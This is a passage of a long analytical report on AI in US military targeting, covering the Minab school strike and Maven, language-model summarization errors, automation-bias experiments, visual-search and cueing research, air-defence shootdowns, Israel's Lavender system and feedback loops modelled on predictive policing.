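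Two further checks were optional. A commander can order target vetting, in which officials review new images and any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the opening day of a planned campaign would be "unthinkable". Central Command vetted targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this procedure, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. A specialist in preventing civilian harm could also have examined the site, but officials told Bloomberg that none did. Central Command had cut its team of these specialists from ten to one.

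### What is known about the role of AI

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| An American missile hit the school | Missile fragments; a preliminary US inquiry, as The New York Times reported |
| The target record was out of date | Anonymous officials in several news investigations; satellite pictures of the site |
| An analyst noted the change in 2019 | People familiar with the inquiry, speaking anonymously to Bloomberg |
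| Commanders approved targets despite warnings | Three anonymous sources, speaking to CNN |
| Staff expected Maven to catch old data | Anonymous officials, speaking to Bloomberg |
| An AI model picked the school | Not established |

Several accounts blame the data rather than a model. The Washington Post (2026) reported in March that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. The site had been labeled as military for years, so this error could have happened without a detector misreading an image.

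*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) nevertheless cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. According to NDTV, officials told Bloomberg that the school's site went into Maven with its old classification and came out as a recommended target for the first day. An algorithm may have ranked it highly, or planners using the platform may have put it on the list. In either case, a ranking by military value would have promoted the site because of the wrong label, much as a high weight for launchers promotes a mislabelled tractor.

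Some Central Command staff also expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for finding flaws in them, and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. People familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government was responsible for the data, but said that users of such tools often come to expect things the contract does not promise.

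This account is hard to reconcile with CNN's, because staff had little reason to wait for Maven to mark old records if the system was already doing so. Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared in the software where targeteers prepare each target but were not copied with the record into Maven. People who saw only the merged map would then have assumed that a record without a warning was sound. This explanation is a guess, and computer logs from the day could confirm or refute it.

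The international law blog Völkerrechtsblog argues that separating "human error" from the AI systems used in targeting may be a mistake, because those systems shape how people process intelligence. The argument seems right about responsibility for the strike as a whole, but it is less useful to an engineer deciding what to repair, since retraining a detector would not have changed the label in MIDB.

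There are fewer independent sources on Minab than there are articles. The accounts in the Los Angeles Times, NDTV, Zee News and The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* all come from Bloomberg's reporting. The Decoder credits the story of the 2019 remark to the Los Angeles Times, which makes Bloomberg's role harder to see. The New Arab and Straight Arrow News both summarise CNN. Some of the anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg, CNN and The New York Times may also be the same people.

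The Pentagon's inquiry could settle much of this. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered it and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. The investigators submitted their work in April. In October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times) reported that officials called the inquiry nearly complete, while the Pentagon said it was continuing. The elections took place on 3 November, and *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that the findings were still unpublished on 26 November. Bills in both houses of Congress would force the release of the findings, though the House version would require release only to a committee.

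The delay does not seem to come from a lack of evidence. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military knew almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. President Trump said in July that he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what happened.

### Whether speed made the error more likely

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. In earlier conflicts, staff could spend hours preparing a proposed target list and checking that each target suited the purpose of the operation. With Maven, much of that work took minutes, people familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg. One objection to this speed is that it left less time in which someone might have looked at a recent picture. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, pointed out that these were planned targets in a war that the United States chose to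 start, so the haste was avoidable.

How much protection was lost depends on what the slower checks would have involved. If 10 of 1,000 records are out of date and each reviewer catches half of the errors that reach them, five errors remain after one reviewer and about one (10 × 0.5³) remains after three who work independently. But if all three open the same database entry with the same old picture, the second and third find nothing new and five errors still remain.

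The history of the Minab record suggests that the reviews were not independent enough. Several people looked at the building over the years, without the time pressure of a war, and the label stayed the same. Speed may therefore explain why nobody caught the error in February, but not why it was still in the record. According to The Free Press Journal, investigators found that staff were highly confident that the site was a Revolutionary Guard facility.

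If analysts really used to spend 97 percent of their time assembling data, as Maven's founding director recalled, a platform that does this for them should also free hours to check new pictures of each site. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on preventing civilian deaths, said that in his experience such deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that copies the existing way of working would make the same errors faster, and that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent them.

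After the strike, Palantir reportedly gave Maven a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies and reasons to disqualify the target. A person familiar with the function told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies, but didn't say how many. Some targeting experts want an automatic comparison with public sites such as Google Maps, which could have flagged a school inside a supposed naval base. This comparison would be easy to run on every target, but it would miss unmapped places, and an enemy who knew about it could label a barracks as a school.

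### Language models in Maven

A language model is software trained on large amounts of text to produce answers in ordinary language. In Maven, it lets analysts ask questions instead of setting search filters. CSIS cites Sean Batir, Maven's chief technology officer at the NGA until 2025, as saying that the models can process thousands of detections and find patterns across time. They can also suggest what an enemy intends and how to respond. One tool works with documents users upload, and another provides assistants that use an organisation's own information.

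Such a model acts as another filter. An analyst might ask, "What has changed at the naval sites near the strait since January?" The system usually searches the database for passages that resemble the question, then passes the best matches to the model, which writes a short answer. If the search finds 80 percent of the relevant reports and the answer mentions 70 percent of those, the analyst learns of only 56 percent (0.8 × 0.7). An analyst who doubts a detector's output can at least lower the threshold to see what else appears, but a summary has no threshold to lower, and the analyst cannot tell from fluent text that anything is missing.

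The model can also combine the weaknesses of a merged database in one sentence. Given records A to D about the warehouse, it might write that "multiple reports identify the site as an ammunition depot". This would be literally accurate, but it would omit that the reports were copies, that the last observation they were based on was from 2014, and that someone had since seen a furniture shop there.

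Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured such errors by comparing 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. They counted a summary as too general if, for example, it changed a finding from the past tense to the present. Three of the models overgeneralised in 26 to 73 percent of cases, even when asked for accuracy. The odds of a broad generalisation were almost five times as high in summaries by language models as in summaries by people. Changing "was a naval facility in 2013" to "is a naval facility" in a target file would be the same error, and it could get people killed.

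Models make other errors when they summarise many documents at once. Belem, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025), in *From Single to Multi*, asked models to summarise what several documents said about a given topic. In the worst cases, up to 75 percent of the summaries' content on average was wrong or unsupported, though many of those errors were statements too generic to be useful rather than invented facts. When the documents contained nothing on the topic, GPT-4o still wrote a summary 44 percent of the time. If an analyst asks about missile activity at a site and no report mentions any, the summary should say so.

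Machine-written summaries can also omit or misstate their sources. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025), journalists checked about 3,000 answers that four popular AI assistants gave to questions about the news. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31 percent of the answers and major factual errors, including outdated information, in 20 percent.

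These percentages do not carry over directly to Maven. The models are at least a year old, and newer ones may do better. Intelligence reports are often short and follow a fixed format, which should make them easier to summarise than a scientific paper. A system can also link each sentence of a summary to the record behind it so that the analyst can check it. But intelligence reports are full of dates, degrees of confidence and remarks about how reliable a source is, the details that the models dropped. Omission probably needs the most attention, because a link to a source helps an analyst check what is in the summary but not find what was left out.

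The Pentagon would also have to repeat any test when it changes models. Anthropic's Claude has powered Maven's language functions, but after a dispute over the terms of use, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. CSIS reports that Palantir expects to integrate models from other companies. Analysts could learn little about a replacement model from an error rate measured with Claude.

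The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. CSIS more cautiously reports that the Pentagon used Claude through Maven in the war, and that Maven as a whole helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets that day.

In Katrina Manson's book on Maven, an anonymous NGA official claims that language models can raise the number of targets from about 1,000 to 5,000 a day. According to CSIS, the official said the models increased targeting speed fivefold, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. The official's agency supplies Maven's computer vision, and the claim does not include a measure of how many targets were correct.

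At that pace, people could check very little. A targeting cell of 20 people, the size the 18th Airborne Corps used in its exercises, has 9,600 working minutes in an eight-hour shift. That allows 9.6 minutes per target at 1,000 targets a day and less than 2 minutes at 5,000. Opening a recent picture, comparing it with the record and looking for an old remark in another system would take longer than that.

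The war with Iran did not require 5,000 targets a day for long, if at all. US and Israeli forces had struck about 13,000 targets after one month, according to O'Connor, or roughly 430 a day. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted.

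## How analysts respond to a filtered feed

An analyst's check of an alert can fail even when there is plenty of time for it. The analyst may trust the software too much or too little, or may never think of looking where it has marked nothing. Sometimes the material does not reach the analyst at all. On the tree line from the earlier example, these four failures would look like this:

| What goes wrong | On the tree line | Usual name |
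|---|---|---|
| Accepting wrong advice | The analyst confirms the tractor as a launcher | Automation bias (commission) |
| Rejecting right advice | The analyst dismisses the open launcher as a lorry | Algorithm aversion |
| Not looking where there is no alert | The analyst never opens the stored video of the netted launcher | Automation bias (omission) |
| Never receiving the material | The drone sends only cut-outs and erases the video of the netted launcher | Triage trap |

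Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides it into errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is rejecting correct advice from a machine.

The four failures need different remedies. Suppose that 200 launchers pass in front of a unit's drones and the software raises alerts for 120 of them. The analysts wrongly dismiss 24 of those alerts. Of the 80 launchers without an alert, 50 are in stored video that nobody opens and 30 were in video that the drones erased. The unit finds 96 launchers. Persuading the analysts to trust the software more could recover at most 24, and getting them to search the stored video could recover at most 50. Nothing the analysts do could recover the other 30. (Accepting wrong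 advice does not appear in this sum because it adds false targets to the list rather than removing real ones.)

### Talbert's triage trap

Talbert, the Army Reserve officer who saw a disguised role-player escape the hotel cameras, uses the term "triage trap" for a problem he argues is different from automation bias. In automation bias, as he describes it, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. In the triage trap, the system shows only one "best" target and has already removed the rest, so the commander can only approve or refuse it. Making commanders more sceptical would not help much, since they would have nothing to compare the target with. He therefore wants military doctrine to require systems to show competing options.

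This account of automation bias leaves out errors of omission, which psychologists were already studying in the 1990s. An analyst who ignores a road because the software sent no alert about it is also choosing from what the software presents. Talbert's own example fits the older concept quite well, because the hotel footage still existed and an analyst could rewind it.

Talbert's distinction holds when the person could not have looked, which depends on their position in the organisation. An analyst who leaves the video of the netted launcher unopened makes an error of omission. The commander who gets that analyst's target list has no access to the video and could not have found the launcher. The argument is therefore stronger for commanders, who are Talbert's main concern, than for analysts.

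When analysts are short of time, over-reliance on the filter is harder to distinguish from reasonable use. Two analysts cannot open nearly a million image tiles that raised no alert, and their unit installed the filter so that they would not have to. Kahn and colleagues define over-reliance relative to how accurate the technology is and how much is at stake. By that definition, leaving most of the tiles unopened is a bias only when an analyst has a reason to look, such as a radio signal from a wood shown in an unopened tile, and decides against it. Talbert calls "The AI already checked that" one of the most dangerous phrases in operations centres.

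Commanders have never seen every option, because staff officers have always decided which plans to put forward. Talbert concedes that the failure is not new but blames AI for accelerating it. A commander can ask staff officers what they left out, but can find out what software left out only if someone has kept the rejected options. Talbert does not estimate how often a better option goes missing, which would be hard to count.

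### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested future officers by surveying 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They had invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course. They compared the respondents with 702 civilians aged 25 or younger who had attended university. These civilians were among the 9,000 adults in nine countries whom Horowitz and Kahn had surveyed in 2022 for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

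Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten test rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. They gave an answer, received advice, and could then keep or change their answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the survey described this adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. In one of the nine conditions, participants received no advice and could not change their answers.

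The main analysis covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Analysed trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected right AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Model estimate of switching when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 percent are shares of all analysed trials, including those in which the AI was right. To estimate how likely people are to follow the AI when it is wrong, Kahn and colleagues fitted a statistical model to only the 870 trials with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, attitudes to AI, background in AI and practice scores. The estimates are 8.3 percent for cadets (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for civilians (15.0 to 21.3). These are about twice the raw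 shares because the AI was wrong about half the time.

The 44.4 and 45.1 percent figures are harder to interpret because the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI's advice matched the participant's first answer. Kahn and colleagues write that they selected trials in which the advice contradicted it. The 236 cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and the AI gave advice in four of the nine conditions, or about 524 rounds. Since chance decided whether the advice was right, it should have contradicted the cadets in about half of those, or 262, but the analysis has 516 trials. The civilian total has the same problem (702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560, close to the 1,592 in the analysis).

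If so, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice. That would explain why the count of rejections is so high. The AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' trials, so 229 rejections would mean that cadets rejected its correct advice 89 percent of the time, which is hard to believe of people who were mostly positive about AI. The true rate is probably much lower. These counts probably do not support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that both groups were far more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

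The difference between cadets and civilians in following wrong advice is better supported. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets more discerning, though they say they cannot prove it. Skill at the task may also explain the difference. In the practice rounds the cadets got 77 percent right and the civilians 52 percent, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to keep their first answer. The model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only roughly. Timing is another possible explanation, because the civilians took the survey three years earlier, before many people had seen a chatbot make things up. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology.

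The cadets were warier of AI in general than the civilians were. Among civilians, those who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were in the majority by 6.9 points. Cadets also paid more attention to how well tested an adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials with an extensively tested adviser and 4.6 percent with one still undergoing testing. Civilians changed theirs in 11.7 and 11.4 percent of trials, respectively.

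Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the advisers described as "extensively tested" were right no more often than the others, so the cadets were responding to the description rather than to performance. Relying on such a description is usually sensible outside an experiment, but it would not protect them from a system that had passed its tests in the desert and then failed in the snow.

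An adviser that is right half the time is also much less accurate than any detector an army would knowingly buy. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. Officers may therefore follow wrong advice more often with a good detector.

The experiment did not measure errors of omission. Every trial showed participants an aircraft and asked for a decision, and those who received no advice had no chance to revise. When software fails to flag a launcher, no one is asked to make a decision about it. The cadets' 3.9 percent therefore cannot be used to estimate how often officers would overlook something their software had not flagged.

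### Why people miss rare things

Experiments on visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects, fill part of that gap. In the best-known one, Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of pictures containing a target from 50 to 1 percent. The share of targets people missed rose from 7 to 30 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe miss rates rising from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent across a wide range of tasks. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare, so experience offers little protection.

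Caruso and colleagues explain that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they report one, although they are no worse at telling targets from other objects. In effect, people have a threshold like a detector's, and they raise it when they expect to find nothing.

A simple model shows how much the threshold has to move. Suppose that a picture without a launcher gives an analyst 0 units of evidence on average, a picture with one gives 3 units, and the evidence varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. An analyst who reports a launcher at 1.52 units or more misses 7 percent of the launchers and raises false alarms on 6.4 percent of the empty pictures. If the threshold rises to 2.48, the analyst misses 30 percent and raises false alarms on 0.7 percent. This threshold, unlike a detector's, has not been set by anyone, and the analyst may not notice that it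 has moved.

People have a second threshold for how long they search before deciding that a picture is empty. In a picture full of trees and farm machinery, an analyst who stops early can miss a launcher that would have been obvious if they had looked straight at it.

These findings are a point in favour of filtering. In the million-tile example, one tile in 5,000 showed a launcher before filtering, but with the filter's threshold set high, one alert in 14 did. An analyst who finds a launcher every few minutes is more likely to recognise the next one than an analyst who finds one every few days. Launchers are rarer still in the discarded tiles, where only one tile in 12,500 shows one. Analysts who search those tiles to check the filter may therefore miss a large share of the launchers and conclude that the filter is better than it is.

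Analysts may not raise their thresholds as much as people in a laboratory do, because the effect depends on feedback. Many experiments tell participants after every picture whether they were right. When targets are rare, participants mostly hear that they were right to report nothing, and they become less willing to report a target. Caruso and colleagues describe studies of road hazards and blood cells in which people without feedback did not show this shift. In some sorting tasks, people without feedback began to count doubtful objects as targets instead.

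Intelligence analysts often work for weeks without learning what was in an image. As a result, they might miss fewer launchers than expected from the laboratory figures, but also confirm more tractors as launchers.

Telling people that a target is important helps less than one might expect. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, some targets were rare and some earned a larger reward. When rarity and reward conflicted, rarity had the stronger effect on what people found.

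### What happens beside a cue

A filter also directs attention within an image by drawing a box around something. Researchers who study visual search call such a mark a cue. In a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull tested whether a cue to one target makes people overlook another (*Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, 1998).

Eight Army personnel and eight civilians each sat in a small room whose walls showed hilly terrain and searched it for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines. Special glasses showed an arrow pointing towards every tank and half of the mines, but never towards the soldiers. The arrow turned into a frame once the target came into view. One trial in ten also contained a nuclear device close to a tank or a soldier. No arrow pointed to the device, but the researchers made it stand out more from the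 background than the other targets and told participants that reporting it took precedence.

The participants found nearly all the tanks and soldiers. They found 72 percent of the nuclear devices near soldiers, who weren't marked with a cue, but only 53 percent of those near tanks that were. Mines appeared both with and without an arrow, so researchers could compare the two directly. The arrow made participants much faster and no less accurate.

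The 47 percent figure may overstate how often analysts would miss the device, because a trial ended as soon as the participant reported one object. Someone who reported the tank first could not go on to find the nuclear device. An analyst with a real image can keep looking, although one with 400 alerts waiting may not. Tanks also look different from soldiers, so the cue may not account for the whole difference of 19 percentage points. Participants missed more than a quarter of the devices even with no cue nearby, probably in part because the devices were rare.

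Follow-up experiments came closer to the work of drone crews. For *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), Yeh and Wickens had 16 military personnel fly a simulated drone and search for camouflaged targets, with cues that were correct either 100 or 75 percent of the time. Kahn and colleagues seem to overlook this experiment when they call their own results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000), Yeh found that people noticed unexpected targets near a cued object more often when the cues were only partly reliable. Like Lyell and Coiera's finding, this suggests that people may keep looking around when a system makes visible mistakes.

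*Head Up versus Head Down* (Yeh, Merlo and colleagues, 2003) compared cues on a helmet display, which overlay the scene, with cues on a handheld screen. When the helmet display was uncluttered, it helped people find cued targets but made no difference for uncued ones. When the researchers added irrelevant information to it, people were worse at finding targets than with the handheld screen. A map with hundreds of symbols may cause a similar problem.

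Newer experiments have found a weaker effect on uncued targets. In *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, a dissertation that Wickens co-supervised, Warden (2024) had people search for an ordinary target and a rarer, more important one on a desktop screen, through a headset and in virtual reality. Cues cut search times by about one standard deviation, a large effect. When a cue pointed to the wrong object, people tended to follow it, and their error rates rose by more than a standard deviation.

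In each of the three experiments, people missed the important target somewhat more often when the ordinary one had a cue, but the difference was not statistically significant, even when Warden pooled the data from about 120 participants (*p* = 0.14). The pooled 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1 percentage point fewer misses to 10 points more. The 19-point increase reported in 1998 is well outside that range. Warden's results do not refute the older ones, because the tasks differed and her participants saw the important target in only a few trials. But an army that assumed a 19-point loss would probably be overestimating it.

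#### Computer marks on medical images

Computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on scans such as mammograms, is a close medical counterpart to Maven's detectors. The reason for using it is much the same. Cancers are rare among women who attend screening, and *The message matters* cites an estimate that initial screening misses 20 to 40 percent of these cancers.

The marks can also cause harm. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* says recent research points to over-reliance on the marks as an important predictor of bad outcomes. The effect is especially strong when the marks are on the image from the start, and weaker when they appear only after the clinician has made an initial decision. Military platforms usually show the detector's box from the start, because the box leads an analyst to open the image.

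The medical results probably understate the problem for imagery analysts. A radiologist still gets the whole mammogram, with or without marks, and has a duty to read it, while an analyst who works from a list of alerts may never open an image that triggered no alert.

### When false alarms make people ignore alerts

Designers often assume that a miss is worse than a false alarm, so they set a low alert threshold, as decision theory recommends. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) warns that many false alarms can lead people to ignore the system's advice altogether. Psychologists call this the "cry-wolf" effect.

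False alarms can make analysts less careful, which affects the choice between the two thresholds in the million-tile example. The low threshold raised alerts for 180 launchers and the high one for 120. Suppose the unit has enough analysts to open every alert, and they examine all of them carefully when the threshold is high. With the low threshold, they would have to examine at least two-thirds of the alerts carefully (120 ÷ 180) to find as many launchers. That setting produces more than 55 false alarms for every launcher, so the share they examine carefully could easily fall below two-thirds. The unit could then find fewer launchers after lowering its threshold, even though the detector's recall went up.

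Distrust is sometimes justified. The special operations troops who disconnected Maven in Somalia were ignoring bad advice, which is not algorithm aversion. It becomes aversion if the software improves and people keep ignoring it, but a team that has switched off its detector will not notice the improvement unless someone shows it to them.

### Evidence from military operations

Air-defence crews have made both kinds of error, with fatal results. Like Maven, their systems used software to classify objects from sensor data, while people made the decisions.

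#### Patriot, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado in March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing all three airmen aboard. Talbert writes that the crews trusted automated threat classifications over human observations that contradicted them. He treats the shootdowns as automation bias rather than the triage trap because the contradicting evidence was visible.

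According to Britain's official 2004 summary of the Tornado accident, the Patriot system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because of how it was flying. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was probably not working. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. The crew accepted the system's wrong classification, but they had also never received some of the information that could have contradicted it.

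#### USS Vincennes, 1988

The opposite error occurred on 3 July 1988, when the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues present the shootdown as a case of algorithm aversion, writing that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

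The US Navy's investigation supports part of that account. The ship's recordings showed that Aegis had tracked the airliner correctly as it climbed and had received its civilian transponder code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter. The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to misinterpret the data.

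The crew misread the system's answer or passed it on wrongly. They do not seem to have considered it and decided that they knew better, so their error was somewhat different from distrusting a machine. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so he depended on others to tell him. The case shows that a system can hold correct data without the person who decides learning of them.

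The Patriot and Vincennes crews had at most a few minutes to decide and believed they were under attack, so their errors are weak evidence of how often an analyst working through a queue of satellite images makes the same ones.

#### "Accept, accept, accept"

There is little public evidence on how analysts and targeting staff treat Maven's alerts. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) gives an example from the journalist Katrina Manson. An Army artillery targeter was sceptical of the system at first but came to accept it, and then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little information on why the software had flagged them.

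The targeter in Manson's example appears to show automation bias, but frequent acceptance does not prove it. If 95 of 100 suggestions are right, a careful reviewer should accept about 95, which is close to the 100 a careless reviewer might accept. Measuring the bias would require knowing which suggestions were wrong and checking what the targeter did with them, and Manson's example does not include that information. The targeter's lack of information is more worrying than his speed, because without more information he could hardly have identified the wrong suggestions.

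#### Lavender

Israel's Lavender system, which rates people in Gaza by how likely they are to be militants, has caused a sharp dispute over how closely people check a machine's suggestions. In April 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that the target was male. Such a check would catch few errors, since most people whom the system wrongly marks as militants are men. The Israeli military denied that it selected targets in this way and said that its analysts had to examine each one independently.

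Citing a December 2024 investigation by The Washington Post, Kahn and colleagues write in a footnote that the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. Ynet's *Man replaced by machine*, a long summary of that investigation, describes a debate inside the military over whether the AI's recommendations received enough scrutiny. It gives no review times, so it remains unclear whether reviews took only 20 seconds.

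Responsibility for the errors depends partly on whether reviewers approved names without looking properly or commanders had decided to accept a lower level of confidence. The first would be automation bias. In the second case, reviewers who approved doubtful names were following policy, and training them to be more sceptical would have changed little. Both may have happened, because a lower standard produces a longer list, which leaves less time to review each name.

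According to Ynet, Israeli analysts had to verify each target with at least two independent sources when building the target list before the war. The military says its AI tools have reduced harm to civilians and made the process more accurate. Former officers told the Post that reports for commanders often did not make clear whether information came from a person or software. "Everything was treated as the same," one said, and he doubted that the people who wrote the reports always knew the difference. Commanders who read such reports could not have adjusted their trust in the software, because they did not know which statements came from it.

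## How alerts steer later collection and training

An alert can also determine where the next sensor is pointed, a practice armed forces call "tipping and cueing". If a drone's detector flags a launcher beside a tree line, the unit may send a second drone for a closer look. That drone films the trees for an hour and its detector marks several more vehicles, so the place ranks higher on the next day's list. Analysts confirm or reject the new detections, and their answers become labels for training the next detector. A valley that raised no alert gets no second drone, and few pictures of it reach the training data.

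Following up alerts is usually sensible. In the million-tile example, a tile with an alert was about 88 times as likely as a random tile to show a launcher, and a second look may reveal that a suspected launcher is actually a tractor. It does harm when a unit treats the number of detections in a place as a measure of enemy activity, because that number also depends on how often the unit looked there.

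### Two equally active valleys

Suppose a unit has one drone flight a day and two valleys to watch. Enemy vehicles are equally common in both, and a flight over either has a 50 percent chance of adding one detection. The record starts with six detections in the north and four in the south. That lead could easily be chance, since ten detections from two equally active valleys split evenly only about one time in four. But the unit always sends the drone to the valley with more detections.

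| Flights so far | North (average) | South | North's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| 100 | 56 | 4 | 93% |

After 100 flights the north seems 14 times as active as the south, although every detection in the record is correct. If the enemy doubled its traffic through the south, the record would stay the same, because nobody flies there.

### The mathematics of the loop

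The same problem arises in predictive policing, which uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models it with an urn that contains one ball for each recorded crime, red for one area and black for the other. Each day the police draw a ball at random, patrol the area of that colour and put the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

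This rule is milder than always following the leader, because the south would still get 40 percent of the early flights. Even so, the police never learn that two areas are equally active. The long-run share of patrols that go to the first area is a random draw from a beta distribution. With starting counts of six and four, the probability of a share *x* is proportional to

*x*⁵ × (1 − *x*)³

The north's final share of flights averages 60 percent. It exceeds three-quarters about one time in six, and the south ends up with most of the flights one time in four. The final share is within five percentage points of an even split only about one time in five. More flights do not correct the error, because the early ones largely determine where the share settles.

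If the areas differ at all, the busier one eventually gets every patrol. Let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the numbers of balls and *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ the chances that a patrol finds a crime. The probability that the next new ball belongs to the first area is

*n*₁*λ*₁ / (*n*₁*λ*₁ + *n*₂*λ*₂)

In the urn model, an area with a higher crime rate *λ* gains balls faster, and the extra balls bring it more patrols. Ensign and colleagues give the example of two areas with crime rates of 10 and 11 percent, where all patrols eventually go to the area with the higher rate.

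The busier area can take a very long time to draw most of the patrols. On the model's average path, the quieter area's ball count grows as the 10/11 power of the busier area's. If both start with five balls, the busier area gets 90 percent of the patrols only after more than 150 billion recorded crimes. When two areas have nearly equal rates, early luck therefore matters much more than the small difference between those rates.

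The effect develops faster when the gap is larger and old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated patrols in two areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use. The busier area should have received 56.7 percent of the patrols. Each record had a 1 percent chance of disappearing every day, and within 1,000 days the police were sending nearly every patrol to the busier area.

Reports that do not depend on patrols, such as residents' calls, reduce the error. The table shows the results of the researchers' formula for the areas with rates of 10 and 11 percent, assuming that these reports reflect the true rates.

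| Weight of outside reports | Long-run share of patrols to the busier area |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 100% (the correct share) | 52% |

If the two valleys are equally active, any steady stream of accurate outside reports eventually restores an even split between them. An army that regularly gets independent reports on both valleys, such as from its own patrols, is therefore much better protected than one that relies on its drones alone.

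#### The correction

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction that leaves the prediction software unchanged and filters only the data that go into it. The more often patrols visit an area, the fewer of their finds there should count. If 90 percent of patrols go to one area, the police discard 90 percent of the crimes they find there from the training data, and 10 percent of those they find in the other. The areas then add records in proportion to

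0.9 × 0.1 × *λ*₁ and 0.1 × 0.9 × *λ*₂

so only the difference in crime rates remains. Instead of discarding records, the police could give each one a weight inversely proportional to how often they visit the area. When the researchers applied the correction to PredPol, a commercial policing program, its predictions fluctuated around the correct ratio instead of varying wildly from run to run, although they were still noisy.

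A military unit would apply this correction only to the count that decides where drones fly, since a launcher found in the busy valley still belongs on the target list. The correction also requires some flights to each valley. If drones always fly to the valley with the higher count, the south gets no flights, and weighting cannot replace the missing data. If the unit sent one flight in ten to the south, then after 100 flights it would have about 5 detections from 10 flights in the south and 45 from 90 in the north. Dividing detections by flights gives 0.5 for both.

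#### How far the comparison holds

The comparison fits best where a few drones search enemy territory and no one on the ground reports what they miss. It fits less well for satellites that photograph both valleys on a fixed schedule, because they photograph the south even if nothing there raised an alert.

Armies also have a different aim from Ensign and colleagues, who want patrols in proportion to crime. A commander who wants to find as many launchers as possible may be right to send most flights to the busier valley and only enough to the other valley to notice a change there.

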